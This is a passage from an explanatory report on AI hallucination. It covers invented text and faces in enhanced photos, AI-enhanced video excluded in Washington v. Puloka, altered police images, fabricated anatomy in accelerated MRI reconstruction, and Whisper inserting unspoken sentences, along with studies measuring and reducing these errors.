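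TeReDiff's extra wrong words were therefore avoidable, and TGSR avoided them with little loss in appearance. The rise in MUSIQ is weak evidence of how little was lost, because TGSR adjusts each picture to raise that score. QAlign, a quality score that TGSR doesn't optimize, fell only from 3.551 to 3.534. But scores for whole pictures barely change when a shop sign becomes a blurry patch, so they probably missed some local loss of realism.

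The safeguard is also far from complete. The detector found only about a quarter of the faulty text in pictures from StableSR, an enlarger it had not been trained on. For the smallest quarter of the text in the photographs, TGSR raised precision from 15.0% to 36.5%, so nearly two in three readings were still wrong.

In a larger count from the same project, Hu and colleagues ran PASD, another diffusion enlarger, on artificially degraded pictures and labelled 76.71% of 271,226 pieces of text as hallucinated. That figure overstates the share of legible but wrong words, because the label covers every piece that an AI model failed to read correctly, including illegible smears.

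Faces have no spelling to check, so counting errors of identity takes a face-recognition network, as in the test by Ohayon and colleagues.

### Enhanced video in a murder trial

In *Washington v. Puloka*, a court had to decide whether a jury could see AI-enhanced video. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with murder after he shot an opponent and two bystanders during a bar fight. He claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show a bystander's iPhone video that a videographer had enhanced with Topaz Labs software. ZDNET's *In a first of its kind ruling* reports that the enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels as the original. The defence argued that it was sharper and had smoother edges, while the prosecution called it "inaccurate, misleading, and unreliable".

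On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts apply the Frye test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. Film-makers widely use the Topaz software, but *Artificial . . . evidence?*, by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the judge held the relevant experts to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it.

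The judge also relied on two rules of evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. One requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury. The other lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Gizmodo quotes the judge as saying that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He expected the video to muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a separate trial about the software.

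An enhanced frame has 16 times as many pixels as the original, so at least 15 of every 16 are not direct measurements. They can still be accurate, because neighbouring frames of a video show the same scene from slightly different positions, and software can combine them into detail that no single frame contains. The court's difficulty was that nobody could distinguish this detail from detail that came from the training data. The difference could determine the verdict of a jury deciding who moved first.

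The decision may not keep AI-enhanced video out of other trials for long. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported it but expect courts to admit similar technology as it gains acceptance. Acceptance would satisfy the Frye test, but it would not show that a particular blur was a gun. For that, a court would need error rates for objects and actions, rather than pixels, measured on footage as poor as the footage in the case.

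### Altered pictures on police pages

Police forces have also published altered images outside court. In September 2026, a page run by Auckland police showed a recovered bass guitar and described it as a Fender worth $4,299. The real bass was a Fender, but the one in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and readers mocked the valuation. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which credits the broadcaster RNZ, reports that a staff member had used AI to improve the original photograph because it seemed too blurry. The Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* confirms that the police admitted using AI.

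Generative tools can invent details even when the original image isn't blurry. In 2025, a police officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs. The program also altered the packaging, and "none of us caught it", according to the department's statement in Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence Photo*. The error was avoidable because the photograph already showed the packaging, and an ordinary photo editor would have added the badge without changing the rest of the image.

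*FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026) reports the same fault in a program that repairs computer-rendered video. The program removed a wet-floor sign from a frame that needed no repair. The sign stayed when the researchers marked the clean frames to be preserved.

Readers could spot the mistake in the guitar because they knew what a Squier costs, but few people could spot a wrong face in an appeal for witnesses, since the police publish such pictures because they don't know who the person is. In September 2026, the sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, withdrew an AI-altered picture it had posted to help identify people connected with a break-in at a speedway. Sheriff Drew Robinson then ended the practice, Weston (2026) reported in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*.

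Police in Leesburg, Virginia, took a narrower approach after an armed robbery. They knew from a grainy image and from witnesses that the suspect wore a Baltimore Ravens sweatshirt with a five on it, so they had ChatGPT produce a clearer picture of the clothing. FOX 5 DC's *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* reports that they cropped out the face ChatGPT had drawn. The part they published showed clothing they already had evidence for, whereas the face would have been a guess.

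### Uses for which invention is harmless

Defenders of enhancement can reply that its whole purpose is to invent detail. They can argue that nobody enlarges a 16-by-16 picture to recover lost information, because that is impossible, and that the only choice is between a plausible picture and a useless one. Menon and colleagues take this position in their documentation, where they call the StyleGAN version of PULSE purely an art project.

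Inventing detail is acceptable where nobody relies on it, as with the grass in an old film or the face of a fictional character, which has no original to misrepresent. A photographer may also prefer a picture of the moon with the correct craters added to one that shows only a white disc.

Photo enhancement fails when a viewer treats the invented detail as a record, which can happen in private life as well as in court. A family restoring the only photograph of a great-grandmother wants to see her face, so a sharp portrait of a stranger is worse than a blurred one of her. Enhancement can also mislead when nobody intends it to. The Auckland employee only wanted a nicer picture for Facebook, but the result misidentified stolen property.

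Police have long used artists' sketches, which also contain guesses. But witnesses know to expect only a resemblance because a sketch looks like a drawing, whereas an enhanced face looks like a photograph. Publishing several faces that all fit the same blurred image would convey some of the uncertainty about the person's appearance. PULSE can already produce such a set, but every face would come from StyleGAN's prior, and the real person's face might not be among them.

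## Medical scans with features added or removed

Filling in missing data lets patients leave the scanner sooner, a benefit that has no equivalent in photo enhancement. The risk is also greater in medical imaging, because a program can cover a tumour with healthy-looking tissue or draw a blood vessel that the patient doesn't have.

### Shorter scans from fewer measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how much of each of many wave patterns, from coarse to fine, the image contains, and a computer adds the patterns together to make the picture. The scanner collects these frequency samples one line at a time. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) explains that hardware limits fix the rate at which lines are collected, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer of them.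 A 4X scan collects a quarter of the lines, and an 8X scan collects an eighth.

Arefeen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, point out that MRI is more sensitive than X-ray computed tomography (CT) to strokes caused by a blocked artery. But an MRI scan usually takes longer, which can delay treatment, and movement by the patient degrades the images more.

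Older methods make up for some of the missing lines by combining signals from several receiver coils or by assuming the image has a simple mathematical description. Learned methods allow larger gaps because they also use a prior learned from earlier patients' scans.

### The part of an image that the scanner doesn't measure

In a two-pixel image with brightness values 8 and 2, the frequency samples are the sum, 10, and the difference, 6. A scanner that skips the difference takes half as long, but its data show only that the pixels add up to 10.

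Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, divide every image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that they don't. For this image, the division is

(8, 2) = (5, 5) + (3, −3)

The measured part, (5, 5), has the same sum as the image. The unmeasured part, (3, −3), has a sum of zero, so it contributes nothing to the data. For a real scanner, let H be the matrix that turns an image θ into measurements. Its pseudoinverse, H⁺, turns measurements back into the image with the smallest sum of squared pixel values that fits them. Then

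θ_meas = H⁺Hθ and θ_null = θ − H⁺Hθ

Bhadra and colleagues also count as unmeasured any component that the scanner registers so weakly that noise would swamp it.

A reconstruction program has to take the unmeasured part from its prior. For the two pixels, it could return (5, 5), (8, 2) or (2, 8), and all three would match the data perfectly. A common test of faithfulness therefore can't tell them apart. In this test, researchers calculate what the scanner would have measured if the output were the true image, then compare the result with the actual measurements. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, that an error in the unmeasured part doesn't change the test result at all. The more lines a scan skips, the larger that part becomes and the less the test covers.

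The test still catches some errors. An output of (2, 2), with the bright pixel erased, has a sum of 4 and fails. A real lesion also affects some of the measured samples, so erasing a large one leaves a mismatch. But a small lesion changes those samples so little that the mismatch can disappear in the noise.

The hospital has a remedy that the owner of an old photograph lacks, because it can scan the patient again and collect more lines.

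### How training data can add or remove tumours

The prior depends on whose scans went into training. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied what happens when the share of sick patients in the training images is wrong. Their networks translated one type of MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1-weighted). They showed the effect of training outputs to match a target distribution, although their networks started from complete images rather than reconstructing them from partial data.

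Suppose that 50 of 100 incoming scans show a tumour, but only 20% of the T1 training images do. If half the outputs show tumours, a critic can use the difference to tell them from the training images. To match the training images, the translator must produce only 20 images with tumours, so it has to erase tumours from at least 30 scans. If 80% of the training images showed tumours, it would have to add false tumours to at least 30 scans. In general, the share of scans with a changed diagnosis is at least |s − t|, where s is the share of incoming scans that show tumours and t is the share of training images that do.

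Equal shares of scans with tumours don't guarantee a correct result either. The translator could remove ten real tumours and add ten to healthy brains, and the proportions would still match.

Using simulated brain scans, the researchers varied the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100% across 11 levels. They trained three kinds of network at each level, for a total of 33 models. A separate classifier, which was right 80% of the time, stood in for a doctor and judged translations of 300 unseen scans.

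The effect was largest for CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. Half of its input images showed tumours throughout, but the classifier found tumours in more of the translations as the share of target images with tumours rose. As a safeguard, CycleGAN requires a second network to turn the translation back into the original. But the first network can remove a visible tumour and still leave hidden information in the translation that lets the second network restore it.

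A network trained only for pixel accuracy on matched pairs, with no critic, showed the least bias. It failed on tumours only when its training images contained none. Dropping the realism term makes a network less likely to alter a scan in a way that changes the diagnosis, but the network can still fail on diseases absent from its training images.

The training proportions were deliberately extreme, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a hospital. The errors were avoidable, though, because the FLAIR image contained evidence of the tumour that the training overrode.

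### Early stress tests

Two projects around 2020 tested networks that reconstruct scans from partial data. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) examined six networks for MRI and CT in three ways.

The researchers first searched for a tiny change r to the image that would alter the output as much as possible. They made ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while keeping ‖r‖ small, where f is the network, y is the original measurement and A represents the scanner. Changes too faint to see produced serious errors, some of which looked like plausible anatomy. In one series, a heart symbol they had placed in a brain image gradually vanished from the output of a network called AUTOMAP.

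The researchers then added small playing-card symbols and letters to the images to stand in for details such as tumours. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. A network called Deep MRI preserved them, although its training images contained no such symbols. However, tiny changes could disrupt Deep MRI, and the researchers found that networks resistant to one problem tended to be vulnerable to the other.

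Finally, they tested five of the networks with more samples than the networks had been trained on. Three produced worse images, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI got better. A hospital that collected more samples during a scan to settle a doubtful finding could therefore get a less accurate image, unless it also used a network trained for that many samples.

As a check, Antun and colleagues ran established methods that don't use neural networks on the same data. The tiny changes didn't affect these methods, so the networks had failed on problems that other programs could solve. But the researchers found the changes by searching for the worst case, and they accept that harmful ones may be rare in practice.

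For the 2020 fastMRI challenge, Muckley and colleagues supplied data from 7,299 ordinary clinical brain scans and kept the complete versions of 894 for evaluation. The organisers removed lines of data to simulate 4X acceleration in one track and 8X in another, and eight teams reconstructed the scans. A third track used 4X data from scanners whose makers were not represented in the training set. The organisers chose three finalists in each track by structural similarity (SSIM), a score of up to 1 that compares local patterns in two images. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists by how well their reconstructions showed disease in 18 cases, using the complete scans as a reference.

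The radiologists ranked the image with the highest SSIM score first in 16 of the 18 cases. They agreed less about teams with similar scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.457 at 4X and 0.386 at 8X. Several said that no image in the 8X track or the track with unfamiliar scanners would be acceptable.

Some images also contained invented anatomy. One 4X image showed a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An 8X image had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and an image from an unfamiliar scanner had a false groove in the surface of the brain. In other cases, a network turned an abnormality into what looked like a normal groove or vessel. These images had high SSIM scores.

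SSIM could drop sharply for harmless reasons. One team lost about 0.3 points because its images showed the air around the head as almost black, while the real scans had noise there. By comparison, only 0.005 points separated the first and third teams in the 4X track.

### Why image scores miss a lesion

Mai and colleagues calculate how little an erased lesion changes PSNR:

|ΔPSNR| = 10·log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

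Here f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across, in a brain of 1.4 litres has an f of about 0.00007. Even if r is 100, PSNR falls by only 0.03 dB. Perfect realism can lower PSNR by up to 3 dB, a hundred times as much, so a tiny loss of PSNR does not show that a lesion has survived.

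To measure how well scores detect such errors, researchers need images in which they know where every hallucination is. Human labels are unreliable. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for *HalluGen*, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The project therefore made hallucinations on purpose. It degraded 1,450 brain images to resemble scans from a cheaper scanner with a weaker magnet, and a diffusion model then restored each image three times. The first output was an ordinary restoration. In the second, the program made selected patches less consistent with the input. In the third, it made patches less like the true image while keeping them consistent with the input, an error that comparison with the input can't detect. The resulting 4,350 images looked convincing, and two experts who tried to tell the altered ones from ordinary restorations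 were right only 50.5% of the time.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a hallucinated image gets a worse score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. SHAFE, which the project developed, compares neural-network features as LPIPS does, but patch by patch, with the most weight on the worst patches. The detector in the last row is the only method that doesn't need the true image. It uses just the degraded input and the output. The last column comes from 300 human-labelled outputs of ordinary restoration programs.

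| Method | Hallucination contradicts the input | Hallucination fits the input | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE (DINOv3 features) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained detector | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Standard image-quality scores were little better than guessing at detecting hallucinations. When a hallucination was consistent with the input, the altered image had a better SSIM score than the unaltered one more than half the time. The detector did well when the output contradicted the input, but much less well when it was consistent with the input.

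Even going by the better results, this version of SHAFE would raise many false alarms. At its best threshold on the artificial images, it missed 30% of hallucinated images and flagged 26% of clean ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contained a hallucination, it would catch 35 of them and flag 247 clean images. The figures may differ for accelerated MRI, since blurring and shrinking an image removes different information than skipping frequency lines does.

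### What radiologists find in faster scans

The best evidence for these methods comes from doctors who read the images. *Advancing MRI Reconstruction*, a review of learned methods, describes a study of abdominal organs in which imaging time fell by more than 85% with no significant difference in image quality or in the number or measured size of lesions found.

Diffusion models can also produce images that specialists like. Arefeen and colleagues trained one on brain scans from about 4,000 people and adapted it to stroke imaging with data from only 20 patients. They then removed half the data from 80 other patients' scans and reconstructed the images. Two neuroradiologists rated the reconstructions and the standard images without knowing which were which. The first rated images from all 80 patients and gave the reconstructions an average of 4.8 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with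 4.5 for the standard images. The second rated images from 21 patients and gave the reconstructions 4.0 and the standard images 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The first reader's preference for images made from half the data is encouraging, but it reflects their appearance, since they can't contain more evidence about the patient than images made from all the data. The readers scored noise, sharpness and the outlines of normal brain structures, but were not asked whether they could find the stroke. Their agreement with each other ranged from poor to fair.

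A similar gap appears in heart imaging. In *A Spatio‐Temporal Diffusion Model for Cardiac Real‐Time Imaging*, a video diffusion model had the best PSNR and SSIM of the four reconstruction methods tested. Expert readers rated its images higher than the standard scan for sharpness (4.3 versus 3.8) but lower for freedom from artefacts caused by missing samples (3.8 versus 5.0).

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, tested diagnosis directly. Eight experienced radiologists looked for significant cancer in scans of 120 men, of whom 25 had it. The reconstruction network, which was not a diffusion model, combined a learned prior with repeated checks against the data. In the table, AUC is the probability that a patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a patient without it. The T2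 scan is the one the researchers accelerated, and the full examination adds another type of scan at normal speed.

| Speed of the T2 scan | AUC, T2 scan alone | AUC, full examination | Visual quality, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| Three times faster | 0.82 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| Six times faster | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.81 |

At the highest speed, a T2 scan that normally took about three to nine minutes would take 30 to 90 seconds. The differences in detection were not statistically significant (p = 0.08 for the T2 scan alone), and in the full examination the radiologists' sensitivity to cancer was 97% at every speed. This is a serious argument for faster scans, especially where patients wait long for appointments.

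But a non-significant difference doesn't establish equal performance. With the T2 scan alone, the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC between normal and sixfold speed ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. Detection also tended to fall while visual quality held steady, so radiologists would not have noticed a loss from how the pictures looked. The threefold speed-up came from measuring each line once instead of averaging three measurements, and only the sixfold version skipped additional lines. The study therefore provides little evidence about networks that fill much larger gaps in the data.

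High average agreement between scans can also mask an important difference in a single patient. Mai and colleagues describe a comparison of a two-minute brain examination with a ten-minute one in 66 patients, in which two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis in 65. In the other patient, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was less conspicuous on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the reconstruction may not have caused the difference.

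### Tests that could satisfy a regulator

Antun and colleagues offered their stability test to government agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, a paper that explicitly does not represent FDA policy, agency scientists Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of three kinds of existing test. Scores such as PSNR can miss small features. Bench tests use objects with simple discs, wires or bars, which don't show how a network will treat real anatomy. Diagnostic tests measure whether a person or program can find a specified lesion, but hallucinations are unpredictable and may take other forms.

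One method for detecting hallucinations compares each small patch of the output with the same patch of a complete reference scan, measuring how closely they agree at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. If agreement falls below a set level at too coarse a scale, the program flags the patch for an expert to check. The strictness of the cutoff is based on hallucinations that experts have already identified.

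The researchers tried this on a network that enlarged CT images fourfold. In one image, the network had turned a single loop of bowel into two. The method flagged 3.7% of patches when the images were processed smoothly, like the training data, and 6.5% when the same patient's images were processed more sharply. These figures depend on the chosen cutoff and come from one patient, so they are not general error rates. But they show how a manufacturer could compare a network's behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar data. The method can't find errors in an individual patient's fast scan, because there is no complete scan to compare it with.

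Mai and colleagues put more weight on diagnostic tests, because only these show whether a doctor would still find the disease. A diagnostic test can show that a known type of lesion survives without revealing what else has changed. A patch comparison can find such unexpected changes, though it doesn't show whether they matter.

Few studies provide either kind of evidence. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies and found only 57 that used human readers and 18 that recorded both readers' judgements and an image score on the same data. They based most of these counts on titles and abstracts, so the true numbers may be higher. Suitable test data are also scarce. None of the public datasets they examined includes raw scanner measurements of acute strokes or bleeding, so a manufacturer testing whether its software preserves signs of an acute stroke has to collect its own scans.

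## Speech recognition and noise removal that supply unspoken words

Errors in a transcript are easier to count than errors in a scan, because a listener can check the text against the recording word by word. Such checks have shown that Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes most speech very accurately but can insert whole sentences that nobody spoke. These sentences are usually fluent, so a reader without the recording may have no reason to doubt them.

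### How a recogniser writes text for silence

Whisper has two main parts. An encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numerical features. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The decoder is a language model that uses both the features and the text it has already written. It gives a transcript w₁, …, wₙ the probability

p(w₁, …, wₙ | audio) = ∏ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, audio)

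and it finishes by choosing an end marker. When speech is clear, the audio largely determines each word. When the sound contains little evidence, the earlier text and the training data have more influence, so the decoder continues with words that would usually come next. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, writes that stopping is what the decoder does worst. It often has to stop early, because the software pads short recordings to 30 seconds. A two-second remark therefore comes with 28 seconds of artificial silence.

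Whisper has a safeguard, described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026). The decoder also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and a filter uses this estimate to reject segments, with a default threshold of 0.6. But the same network produces both the estimate and the false text. Zolkepli adds that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, doesn't offer the filter.

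Bayes' rule shows how training data could cause the problem. Suppose that only one training transcript in 10,000 is empty, and that the sound of a quiet room is 1,000 times as probable if nobody spoke as if somebody did. The odds of an empty transcript are then about 1 to 10. A system that sampled from this posterior would write words about 91% of the time, even though the sound is strong evidence that nobody spoke.

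Real training collections may have a similar gap. Zolkepli points out that developers often train newer recognisers on transcripts produced by Whisper, after cutting the recordings down to speech and filtering out text that looks hallucinated. This cleans the data but leaves almost no examples whose correct transcript is empty, so anyone who tests on such data will also miss the fault. Zolkepli found that Whisper failed on 54.70% of the clips in AudioSet, which come from YouTube, but on only 0.41% of those in GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube recordings cut to the speech.

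### Stock phrases over noise

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the files. A quarter of these transcripts were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Some were credits for a group of volunteer subtitlers, which suggests that Whisper learned these phrases from video subtitles.

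The repetition makes sense because the software normally chooses the most probable token at each step. In Blau and Michaeli's experiment with noisy digits, the most probable estimate filled the page with blank tiles. The equivalent in speech recognition is a polite closing line. Barański and colleagues tested recordings of speech with noise added before or after it. They detected stock phrases or repeating loops in 19.5% of transcripts when the software followed one candidate transcript at a time, and in 28.2% when it searched more thoroughly for probable text by comparing five. This suggests that the problem is in the probabilities themselves.

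The phrase Whisper writes also has little to do with the sound. When the researchers cut or joined 200 recordings to make them all 10 seconds long, Whisper wrote text for 11.6% of them. When they were all 30 seconds long, it wrote text for 62.3%. Whisper often wrote different text for the same sound at different lengths.

Published hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 vary widely because researchers count different things. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output, while other studies ignored punctuation or applied the no-speech filter first.

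| Study | Recordings | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | Any output | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | The same city sounds | Any output left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room noise | Words | 61.9% |
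| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |

Many of these outputs are trivial. More than half of Wang and colleagues' city sounds produced only the word "so", and 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

Programs outside the recogniser can remove much of the false text. Barański and colleagues measured this with the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

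where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words actually spoken. Insertions can push it above 100%. On short recordings of speech with added noise, Whisper's rate was 104.8%. Cutting out everything that a separate speech detector classed as non-speech reduced it to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known stock phrases reduced it to 17.1%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%.

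Both methods have limits. The researchers left "thank you", the most common hallucination, off the deletion list because people actually say it. In a test cited by Wang and colleagues, a popular speech detector classified only 61% of environmental sounds correctly.

### An audit of recorded interviews

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent each one to OpenAI's service twice in April and May 2023.

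To help find hallucinations, the researchers transcribed the same audio twice, since invented words tend to change between runs more than words that were spoken. One person had said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with something close to that, but one continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers hand-checked segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than a human transcript. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

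That figure is the share of segments that failed at least once in two attempts. Those segments produced 312 hallucinated transcripts out of 26,280 in total, so about 1.2% of single runs hallucinated. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any hallucination that comes out the same both times, such as a "thank you" that a system always writes over silence. Repeated runs, like repeated posterior samples of the smudged digit, expose uncertainty only when they disagree.

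Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Of the 312, 19% added violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated broadcasters and websites. In one recording, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained between speakers of similar age, education and background. Pauses are one likely cause, since a speech detector found no voice in 41% of the average aphasia segment, compared with 15% for the control group. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because within each group the segments with hallucinations contained only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia). Segments with more words were also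 more likely to contain hallucinations.

The 187 segments had produced hallucinations in 312 of 374 earlier runs. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the segments still did, an improvement too large to be explained by chance. In a random sample of 250 segments, the researchers found one new hallucination.

They also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them. Another service that hallucinated in a random 1.4% of segments would have had about a 7% chance of producing no hallucinations in this set.

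*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined how such audits can mislead. It compared six services using transcripts from October 2023. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Rev AI, the most accurate service, had error rates of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group.

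Mei and colleagues criticise audits that report only the word error rate, because it gives a false accusation the same weight as harmless errors of the same length. They also show that the correct transcript can be a matter of choice. One speaker said, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". A service can keep every fragment or shorten the sentence to "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Many speakers might prefer the shorter version, but a therapist assessing the speaker's aphasia would need the longer one. An auditor has to decide which version to treat as correct before counting deletions.

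### Recognisers that follow the sound more closely

Other designs give the language model less influence on the output. A recogniser based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) divides the sound into short frames and assigns each one a piece of text or a blank. It then merges repeats and removes the blanks. Each assignment depends on the sound and not on the text chosen so far, and silence naturally produces a row of blanks. A transducer also processes the sound frame by frame, but it adds a small network that uses the text already written.

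This seems to help with noise. Wang and colleagues found that a CTC recogniser produced output only 13.52% of the time on the city sounds for which Whisper almost always did.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested how a CTC recogniser and a transducer fail when they lose their link to the audio. Each model's encoder processes the audio in 17 or 18 successive blocks. Skipping a middle block did little harm, but when the last block was skipped, almost all of the CTC transcripts and most of the transducer's shared no four-word sequence with the speech. A language model classified 354 outputs from this and related experiments and classed none as fluent inventions. The damaged CTC recogniser mostly produced garble such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the transducer got stuck repeating itself.

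Readers of a transcript would notice either failure. But the result doesn't prove that these designs are safe. Only 120 of the 354 outputs came from skipping the last block, and another 120 were controls in which the recognisers still worked almost normally. Removing a block is also very different from playing a poor recording to an intact system. The experiment didn't include Whisper, so it doesn't show whether similar damage would make Whisper invent sentences or produce garble too.

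Both recognisers occasionally invented fluent text when left intact. Sayed and colleagues used an automatic rule to flag suspicious transcripts of degraded or accented speech. The judge confirmed one fluent invention among the 185 flagged transcripts from the CTC recogniser and eight among the 116 from the transducer. In one of them, a remark about birds that resemble dinosaurs became one about a woman and "a diamond sword".

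### Seven recognisers on difficult recordings

*HALAS* (2026), a later project by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, collected such errors from real speech. The researchers ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments of earnings calls. Four were versions of Whisper, two were NVIDIA models with a similar encoder and decoder, and one, Parakeet-TDT, was an NVIDIA transducer. The researchers picked the segments on which the models' transcripts differed most, and paid annotators listened to them and marked any text that had no phonetic connection with the sound. The final collection contains 3,611 segments.

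The share of segments with a hallucination ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2. The researchers looked for hard segments, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 23.8% of the 3,611 segments, so its rate across all 57,390 segments from the calls is at least about 1.5%.

Parakeet's hallucination rate was 33.7%, so the problem also affects transducers and models from companies other than OpenAI. Ten phrases accounted for 83% of Parakeet's hallucinations. A language model graded most of them as minor, such as an extra "okay", but rated more than a quarter as severe distortions of the meaning.

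Thirteen phrases, including "thank you" and "question", appeared among the hallucinations of all seven models. Checking one model's transcript against another's can therefore miss an error that both make. A low word error rate doesn't rule out hallucinations, since some occurred in transcripts with a rate as low as 6.25%.

Barański and colleagues also trained detectors to identify hallucinations from Whisper's internal activity. The best one found 58.5% of the hallucinated transcripts in a test set, and 53.9% of its warnings were correct. Its reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the transcripts without hallucinations, so a smaller share of its warnings would be correct where hallucinations are rarer. At the same rates, if 14 of 1,000 segments contained a hallucination, it would find eight and raise about 86 false alarms. Easier recordings might cause fewer false alarms,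 but a person would still have to listen to many correct segments to find each error.

### Less invention and more deletion

Some attempts to stop Whisper from hallucinating have nearly stopped it from writing anything, even when given speech. Wang and colleagues retrained its whole decoder on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. It then produced output for only 0.01% of the city sounds, but its word error rate on real speech was 100%. They got a much better result by retraining only three of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer. Attention heads are components that combine information from different parts of the text. After this change, Whisper produced output for 15.51% of the noise recordings, and its word error rate on clear English speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

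Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's internal signals without retraining it. They found a pattern that distinguished noises for which Whisper produced text from noises it correctly rejected, and subtracted that pattern as the decoder ran. Applying the change to every recording cut the average hallucination rate on noise from 31.31% to 2.44%. But it also made Whisper large-v3 reject 9.69% of a set of clear speech recordings. Applying it only when the decoder had estimated that speech was probably absent reduced that share to 1.85%, while the average hallucination rate rose only to 3.74%.

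Zolkepli measured both kinds of error in five versions of Whisper by counting how often they wrote words for recordings without speech and how often they correctly transcribed short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice. Versions that invented less also tended to transcribe fewer phrases correctly. Five related models are too few to establish a general law, though, and the two that invented the least had been adapted to Malay by a Malaysian developer, after which they handled most other languages badly. The phrases covered 83 languages, so these two versions may have missed some because they had become worse at those languages, not because they were too prone to leaving out speech.

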